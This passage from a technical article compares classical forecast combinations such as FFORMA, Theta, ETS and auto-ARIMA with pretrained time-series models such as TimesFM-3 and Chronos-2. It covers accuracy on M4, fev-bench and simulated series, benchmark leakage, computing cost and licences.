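A learned selector's accuracy depends heavily on the series used to train it. Talagala and colleagues first trained FFORMPP on about 3,800 series from the first and third M competitions, and its MASE on M4 was 1.87, worse than Theta, ETS or `auto.arima` alone. After they added 10,000 simulated series per frequency, the MASE fell to 1.48. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the monthly series, where the MASE dropped from 1.47 to 0.89. An organisation that uses a selector trained on other people's data should first compare it with the plain median of the pool's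 forecasts on its own series.

*Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble* (Vaiciukynas, Danenas and colleagues, 2021) uses one random forest to rank 22 methods for each series and another to decide how many of the top-ranked ones to average. On 12,561 microeconomic M4 series, tested at horizons of up to ten years, the sMAPE was 11.05 per cent for Theta, 11.41 for M4's Comb benchmark and 9.25 for the equal-weight average of the chosen methods. Weighting each method by one over its rank gave 9.21, again a very small improvement.

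The 17 per cent improvement over Theta is unusually large for M4 data. Vaiciukynas and colleagues did not report results for a plain mean or median of the 22 methods' forecasts, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the learning from that of the large pool. Leakage may also have improved some of the daily results. Talagala and colleagues point out that some daily M4 series are segments or shifted copies of others, so near-duplicates could have been in both the training and the test half.

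### What makes a useful member

Li and colleagues name three properties of a good pool: the accuracy of its members, how little that accuracy varies, and their diversity. Accuracy and diversity can be traded against each other. In an equal-weight average of two unbiased methods, the weaker one improves on the better one alone only if its root mean squared error is not too much higher:

| Correlation between the errors | Largest useful excess error of the weaker method |
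|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 11% |

Competent methods usually make highly correlated errors, because none of them can predict the random part of the future value. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (2020) derives general criteria for when an average beats its members and confirms its main results in simulations and on M4 data.

Correlation also limits how large a pool needs to be. If all members are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two lowers the root mean squared error by 5 per cent and averaging nine lowers it by 9 per cent. The reduction cannot exceed 11 per cent, however many members are averaged. Near-duplicates add even less. ETS and ARIMA have several models in common, and when the software selects equivalent ones, the average counts one forecast twice. Petropoulos and Svetunkov chose their four methods because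 each captures something that the others miss.

M4's Comb benchmark shows how weak methods can improve an average. It averages the forecasts from simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing, and it was more accurate than all three. Simple smoothing ignores the trend and Holt extends all of it, so on a trending series their errors tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Weak members that miss in the same direction do harm. The example series grows, and both naive forecasts of year 4 are too low in almost every quarter:

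| Forecast for year 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Naive | 19.25 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.50 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.56 |
| Multiplicative Holt-Winters | 0.56 |
| Mean of all four | 7.11 |
| Median of all four | 4.03 |
| Mean of the last two methods | 0.50 |

Every pool should be tested against the benchmarks, but they should be included in the average only if they improve it, which depends on the data. On the yearly M4 series, the random walk with drift had the lowest error of any single method and matched FFORMPP's combination of four, with almost no computing time. On quarterly series its error was 15 per cent above that of ETS. On daily series, seasonal naive had a MASE of 24.46 against 3.27 for the naive forecast, probably because the software assumed a yearly season and repeated values from 12 months earlier. An equal-weight average of the pool would include a tenth of any such error.

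TBATS is a stronger candidate. Its MASE was 1.19 on quarterly series and 1.05 on monthly ones, against 1.17 and 0.93 for `auto.arima`. On weekly series it was the best single method, with 2.49 against 2.55. FFORMPP chose TBATS as one of its four methods for 87 per cent of quarterly and 83 per cent of monthly series, compared with 11 and 16 per cent for the naive forecast. FFORMPP selects methods for their low predicted error, so these shares do not prove that the combination would have been worse without TBATS.

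A direct test removes a member and measures the loss. *FRANS* reports that FFORMA's accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent when one method was left out. No single member is essential when eight others remain and the weights can adjust, but this does not mean that several can go at once. Talagala and colleagues' results for medians of different sizes cover that case:

| Methods in the median | MASE, quarterly | MASE, monthly |
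|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| All 10 | 1.22 | 0.95 |

FFORMPP added the methods in order of predicted error. Four to six were enough, and adding the rest made the forecast worse, even though the median limits the influence of poor members. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2019) developed a rule called forecast islands that finds such a cut-off automatically. According to Talagala and colleagues, the rule uses quantiles to divide the forecasts into groups and identify the ones worth combining, without a trained model.

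### The cost of a larger pool

Most combinations require running every method in the pool on every series. Petropoulos and Svetunkov timed their four methods on simulated monthly series, using a laptop processor. With five years of data, the combination took 1.9 seconds per series and ETS alone took 0.5. With 20 years, it took 4.3 seconds and ETS took 0.8. They note that large retailers need close to a million forecasts a day. At 1.9 seconds each, a retailer would need about 22 such processors running constantly.

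The methods in a pool take very different amounts of computing time. On 100 monthly M4 series, Talagala and colleagues measured 448 seconds for `auto.arima`, 116 for ETS, 38 for TBATS, 33 for the neural network, 29 for Theta and under 1 second for each of the others. `auto.arima` used two-thirds of the 666-second total. If leaving out one method reduces accuracy by less than 1 per cent, as in FFORMA, a firm short of computing time should first test its pool without `auto.arima`, or with tighter limits on its search.

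Predicting which methods to run could save time too, but the published saving is doubtful. Talagala and colleagues report that FFORMPP took 190 seconds on those 100 series, less than a third of the time for the whole pool. But FFORMPP chose `auto.arima` for 89 per cent of monthly series, and running that method alone would take about 400 seconds. The 190 seconds probably cover only computing the features and predicting the errors, not fitting the four chosen methods.

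## The classical pool against pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model, also called a time-series foundation model, is a large neural network that its developers train once on a very large number of time series. Users then apply it to new series without searching over models or estimating parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting. They supply the past values of a series and receive a forecast for every step of the horizon, usually as a set of quantiles.

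Google released its latest pretrained forecasting model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that it has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic observations. The model rescales a series and cuts it into patches of 32 observations. In its attention layers, each patch draws on the earlier patches of the same series. The model then predicts all the future patches in one pass, with nine quantiles for each step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

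Amazon's Chronos-2 is a smaller network of a similar kind, with 120 million parameters. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026, *Chronos-2*) trained it partly on artificial series that they generated from autoregressive and exponential smoothing processes, which are related to the classical models. Unlike the classical pool, both networks can use related series and outside variables such as prices or holidays.

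### Scores on the public benchmarks

Most comparisons use two public collections, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. GIFT-Eval contains 144,000 series with 177 million observations, according to *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026). *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced the collection, included naive, seasonal naive, auto-ARIMA and Theta among its baselines.

Theta does worse than seasonal naive on GIFT-Eval, where Ansari and colleagues report that its MASE is 9 per cent higher and its quantile loss 24 per cent higher. TimesFM-3 does much better. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides the series into eight groups and compares errors with seasonal naive in each, using its own error measure. Across the groups, TimesFM-3's error was 30 to 49 per cent lower than seasonal naive's at short horizons, 20 to 38 per cent lower at medium ones and 16 to 37 per cent lower at long ones.

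Amazon researchers built fev-bench, which has 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, test small datasets from up to 20 forecast origins and summarise each method's accuracy by a skill score:

skill = 1 − exp(average over tasks of log(error / error of seasonal naive))

The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of a method's errors relative to those of seasonal naive. A skill of 30 per cent means an error about 30 per cent lower than seasonal naive's on a typical task. CatBoost, which combines decision trees, and TFT, a neural network, are trained separately on each dataset.

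| Method | Skill, MASE | Skill, quantile loss | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% | 42.2% | 1.9 |
| TiRex (pretrained, from NX-AI) | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 |
| CatBoost | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.5 |
| TFT | 20.5% | 32.2% | 828.8 |
| Statistical ensemble | 16.4% | 20.7% | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

The statistical ensemble, which came sixth in M4, is the median of four classical methods. Dividing Chronos-2's value of 1 − skill by the ensemble's (0.645 / 0.836) shows that its MASE is 23 per cent lower. By the same calculation, TiRex's is 16 per cent lower than the ensemble's. TiRex is the fairer comparison for a univariate pool because it also uses only a series' own past. Chronos-2 had outside variables on many tasks, and on the 42 tasks where these vary over time, they raised its quantile-loss skill from 40.9 to 47.0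 per cent. The ensemble failed on four tasks and was given the seasonal naive score on them, but excluding those tasks would raise its MASE skill only to about 17 per cent.

By September 2026, the top places on the fev-bench leaderboard had gone to newer models, namely TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a pretrained tabular model that can also forecast.

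The *BOOM leaderboard* lists the individual classical methods beside an older generation of pretrained models. BOOM is a benchmark of software monitoring data from Datadog, which also develops the leading model, Toto. The table gives errors relative to the naive forecast.

| Method | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Toto 1.0 | 0.617 | 0.375 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.725 | 0.447 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.824 | 0.736 |
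| ETS | 0.842 | 1.975 |
| Naive | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Theta | 1.123 | 1.018 |

As on fev-bench, the gap is wider for whole distributions than for point forecasts. ETS has decent point forecasts, but its CRPS is twice that of the naive forecast, likely because ETS models with a changing slope have intervals that widen very quickly.

These benchmarks have a different mix of frequencies from the M competitions. Monthly, quarterly and yearly data make up 15 of the 96 datasets in fev-bench and 7 of the 55 in GIFT-Eval, but 95 per cent of the series in M4. Much of the evidence for the classical pool therefore comes from frequencies that are a small part of the new benchmarks. Shchur and colleagues found almost the same ranking when they gave every group of frequencies equal weight, but the gaps between methods may still vary with frequency.

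### Weak baselines and familiar test data

Hyndman, who wrote much of the classical software, argues that pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts but have not yet been shown to be more accurate in general. He relies partly on a 2024 article by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers on these models often left out statistical benchmarks, implemented them poorly or chose them selectively. Some papers also used single classical methods as benchmarks, although the strong classical results had come from ensembles.

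In Google's announcement, Jain and Sen rank TimesFM-3 first on three benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, but only among pretrained models. Their ranking does not show whether the model beats auto-ARIMA.

The criticism applies less to fev-bench, which includes ETS, auto-ARIMA, Theta and a strong ensemble. Its main weakness is that each of its statistical methods can model only one seasonal cycle. It has 22 hourly datasets, and many hourly series have both a daily and a weekly cycle. Adding TBATS or MSTL, which can model both, might close part of the 16 per cent gap to TiRex.

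The other dispute concerns leakage. Hyndman cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only 6 per cent of the datasets were in none of the models' training data. The other 94 per cent includes any dataset that even one model had trained on, so a typical model may have seen a smaller share. On fev-bench, the reported overlap is zero for Chronos-2, 10 per cent of tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28 per cent for Moirai-2.0, another pretrained model.

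Shchur and colleagues ask developers to declare every task whose data they used in training, even if they used only the data before the forecast origin. They replace a model's results on its declared tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. When they instead dropped Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that at least one developer had declared, the ranking of the other models did not change.

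This is a serious attempt to remove leakage, but it depends on honest and complete declarations. It also does not count training on the same data at another frequency, so training on the daily version of an hourly series need not be declared. Shchur and colleagues reply that nobody can yet reliably detect leakage from a model itself. Secret test data would hide which series a model gets wrong, and waiting for new data would take months.

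Hyndman attributes indirect leakage to shocks that affect many series at once, and declarations cannot remove this leakage either. He recommends that organisations test the models on their own data using rolling origins and compare them with well-implemented statistical methods.

Some practitioners also doubt that the gains are large enough to matter. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models* (shako, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger who has built forecasts at Amazon and Stripe notes that the best models cut seasonal naive's error by only about a third, and concludes that the series contain little more structure to learn. This is one possible explanation, but the share of seasonal naive's error that no method can predict varies between series, so a cut of a third may be close to the maximum on some and far from it on others.

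### A simulation on series that no model has seen

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim Khaled Ebrahim and Somaia El-Kotory of Alexandria University avoided leakage by simulating their test data. They combined nine processes with four series lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations) to get 36 scenarios. They generated 200 series for each scenario, or 7,200 in total, and every method forecast the next 12 steps.

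| Process | Classical family that contains it |
|---|---|
| Autoregression with one term | ARIMA |
| ARMA(1,1) | ARIMA |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | ARIMA |
| ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)12, seasonal | ARIMA |
| ETS(A,A,A), seasonal | ETS |
| Level with one large jump | Neither |
| Logistic growth towards a ceiling | Neither |
| Intermittent demand, about 70% zeros | Neither |
| Autoregression with changing error variance | ARIMA, for the mean only |

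The classical methods came from StatsForecast with its default settings and received the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised the series, but Google trained it partly on synthetic data, which may have included similar processes.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory divided each method's mean MASE by the lowest mean MASE in that scenario. In the seasonal ARIMA scenario with 24 observations, for example, auto-ARIMA's mean MASE was 2.284 and the lowest, from seasonal naive, was 1.029, so auto-ARIMA's ratio was 2.22. The table gives each method's median and highest ratio across scenarios.

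| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and auto-ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 scenarios, auto-ARIMA in 10, and the other classical methods together in 10. In paired tests, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than auto-ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. It beat the three-method mean in 27 scenarios and lost to it in 3. Its main advantage over auto-ARIMA is therefore that it had no very bad results, which is useful to an organisation that cannot inspect each series.

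Pretrained models in general do not share that advantage. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, so none of them was clearly safer than auto-ARIMA. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory drew new parameters for every series and added outliers and extreme errors, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest worst ratio among the classical methods stayed above 2.

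### Two seasonal cycles or four

Most of the large failures of ETS and auto-ARIMA occurred on seasonal series with only 24 observations, or two years of monthly data. The table shows the mean MASE.

| Process and length | Seasonal naive | Theta | ETS | Auto-ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,A,A), 24 | 1.139 | 3.154 | 3.025 | 1.574 | 1.152 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 24 | 1.029 | 4.146 | 3.602 | 2.284 | 1.321 |
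| Seasonal ARIMA, 48 | 1.021 | 1.944 | 1.720 | 1.014 | 1.295 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 96 | 1.005 | 2.910 | 2.407 | 0.886 | 1.124 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 200 | 1.053 | 4.155 | 1.085 | 0.886 | 1.161 |

On series of 24 observations generated by an ETS process, ETS had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive. Both ETS and auto-ARIMA chose non-seasonal models for all 200 series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory found the same failures in R's forecast package.

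When a series has only two seasonal cycles, the selection rules make a seasonal model hard or impossible to choose. For ETS, the AICc correction is so large that a seasonal model without trend gets a lower AICc than simple exponential smoothing only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by a factor of more than 31. R's `auto.arima` cannot choose a seasonal model, however strong the pattern, because it limits the seasonal orders to zero.

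Seasonal naive is already in the pool, so an organisation can guard against this failure. Using seasonal naive for seasonal series with two cycles and auto-ARIMA for everything else would have given a worst ratio of 1.62 in this simulation. The rule benefits from hindsight, and the organisation must know that the series are seasonal. When a seasonality test replaced the true period, seasonal naive lost its advantage on the short series, and the worst ratios were 1.58 for auto-ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3.

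With four or more cycles the result reversed. Auto-ARIMA's error was 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA series and 4 to 12 per cent lower on the ETS series. These processes suit auto-ARIMA by design, so its lead should be smaller on real data. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an external variable made its forecasts worse in seven of eight seasonal scenarios.

Theta got worse as the seasonal ARIMA series grew longer. The seasonal pattern in that process drifts, and Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history.

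### The cost of choosing a model

Auto-ARIMA loses accuracy on short series because it has to choose the orders. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also gave an ARIMA model the true orders, so it only had to estimate the parameters. With 24 observations of the simplest process, this model had a MASE of 1.351, compared with 1.417 for TimesFM-3 and 1.485 for auto-ARIMA. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes at that length, choosing the orders raised auto-ARIMA's error by 10 to 14 per cent.

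Software faults can reduce accuracy even more. On the seasonal ARIMA series with 96 observations, StatsForecast's ETS had a MASE of 2.41, while R's `ets` had 1.04 on the same data. StatsForecast's numerical search stopped at a seasonal smoothing weight near zero, which keeps the seasonal pattern almost fixed, while R found a high weight and a much better fit. With R's result, the worst ratio for ETS outside the two-cycle scenarios falls from 2.72 to 2.13. Anyone who relies on a single implementation can mistake such a fault for a weakness of the method.

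### Intermittent demand and long horizons

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 at first seemed to beat the classical methods by 22 to 26 per cent on MASE. Its point forecast is a median, which is zero or close to zero on such data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore added very simple forecasts. The table gives the range over the four lengths.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
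| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Mean of the past values | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |

Always forecasting zero has the lowest MASE but would leave a shop with no stock. On RMSSE, the mean of the past values is as good as any method in the table. The quantiles of the past values also have a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3's at every length. Demand in this process is independent from one period to the next, so the past average is hard to beat, but demand for real spare parts may have patterns that it misses.

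The researchers then repeated the simulation with a horizon of 48 steps. The table gives worst ratios without the logistic growth process.

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | Auto-ARIMA | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.94 | 2.11 | 3.49 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 2.71 | 1.60 | 2.17 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 3.33 | 1.41 | 1.67 |

With more than two years of monthly data, auto-ARIMA has a smaller worst-case error than the pretrained models. The pretrained models also failed badly on logistic growth that had already levelled off near 200. By step 48, the average forecast had fallen to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. TimesFM-3's MASE on these series was 8.37, against 2.51 for auto-ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive. Nobody knows why the models predict a decline, but comparing the forecasts with the recent level of the series would catch it.

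### M4 series and economic data from 2025–2026

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also tested the methods on real data. They drew 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least 120 observations and scored forecasts for the official 18-month test period. They then repeated the test with only the last 24 months of history. For a third test, they took 101 monthly US economic series and forecast January 2025 to June 2026, which is after the documented training data of TimesFM-3 ends.

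| Method | M4, OWA | M4 with 24 months of history, MASE | Economic series, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.855 | 1.027 | 0.556 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 | 1.087 | 0.593 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 1.046 | 0.607 |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and auto-ARIMA | 0.868 | 1.096 | 0.556 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.891 | 1.175 | 0.540 |
| ETS | 0.900 | 1.129 | 0.572 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 1.150 | 0.602 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 1.306 | 0.896 |

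On M4, the classical combination is within 1 per cent of TimesFM-3. FFORMA, which came second in 2018, has an OWA of 0.831 and is more accurate than every pretrained model. With only 24 months of history, the pretrained models lead the combination by 1 to 6 per cent, which agrees with the simulation. With 48 months, the combination (0.955) and TimesFM-3 (0.961) are nearly equal again.

Auto-ARIMA had the lowest mean error on the economic series. A few series raised TimesFM-3's mean error because it extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Its median error (0.426) was close to auto-ARIMA's (0.411), and the tests found no significant difference between the two. All 101 series describe one economy from one forecast origin, so they provide far fewer than 101 independent comparisons. Still, the results show that the pretrained models' lead on the public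 benchmarks can disappear on new monthly data.

### Applied comparisons

Ansari and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2, tested it on infectious diseases, economic indicators, carbon exchange in ecosystems and river runoff. They chose these cases themselves, but they report that in each one it matched or beat methods that specialists had developed for the task.

Independent results on buildings are less favourable to pretrained models. *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (Mulayim, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on electricity use and indoor temperature. The models did well on datasets from their own training collections, but on new electricity data they were only marginally better than statistical methods. For indoor temperature, they were more accurate than statistical methods at longer horizons but less accurate at shorter ones. Statistical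 methods did best in unoccupied buildings, where energy use repeats in regular cycles. The models tested were early ones, mostly from 2024, and later ones may do better. Their stronger results on familiar datasets than on new ones support the concern about leakage.

### Running time and licences

Hyndman lists low cost and speed among the advantages of classical methods, which is true of some methods in the pool but not of auto-ARIMA. Ebrahim and El-Kotory timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations. The last column shows their times scaled up to 100,000 series on the same hardware.

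| Method | Hardware | Milliseconds per series | Time for 100,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | One processor core | 2.8 | 5 minutes |
| Theta | One processor core | 9.1 | 15 minutes |
| TimesFM-3 | Consumer graphics card | 24.9 | 41 minutes |
| TimesFM-3 | Processor, 12 threads | 47.1 | 78 minutes |
| ETS | One processor core | 106.7 | 3 hours |
| Auto-ARIMA | One processor core | 2,369.7 | 66 hours |

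The classical methods are easy to run in parallel, so 22 cores would finish the auto-ARIMA run in about three hours. TimesFM-3 does not need a graphics card, but it keeps about 1.3 GB of weights in memory. Auto-ARIMA is slow partly because of how it is implemented, since Google's ARIMA_PLUS is also built on auto-ARIMA and runs far faster.

A pool also allows explanations that a pretrained model does not. After a bad forecast, an analyst can inspect the parameters and residuals of an ARIMA model, but TimesFM-3 has nothing comparable to inspect. This may rule it out where a company has to justify its forecasts to a regulator.

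Licences may rule out some pretrained models before accuracy is compared. Google allows only non-commercial use of the TimesFM-3 weights, and commercial or production use needs a separate licence. The TabPFN-3.5 weights have a similar restriction, which also covers using the model's outputs in a company's internal commercial decisions. Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5 have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A firm that wants to run a Google model itself for commercial forecasts therefore has to use TimesFM-2.5 or negotiate a licence for TimesFM-3.
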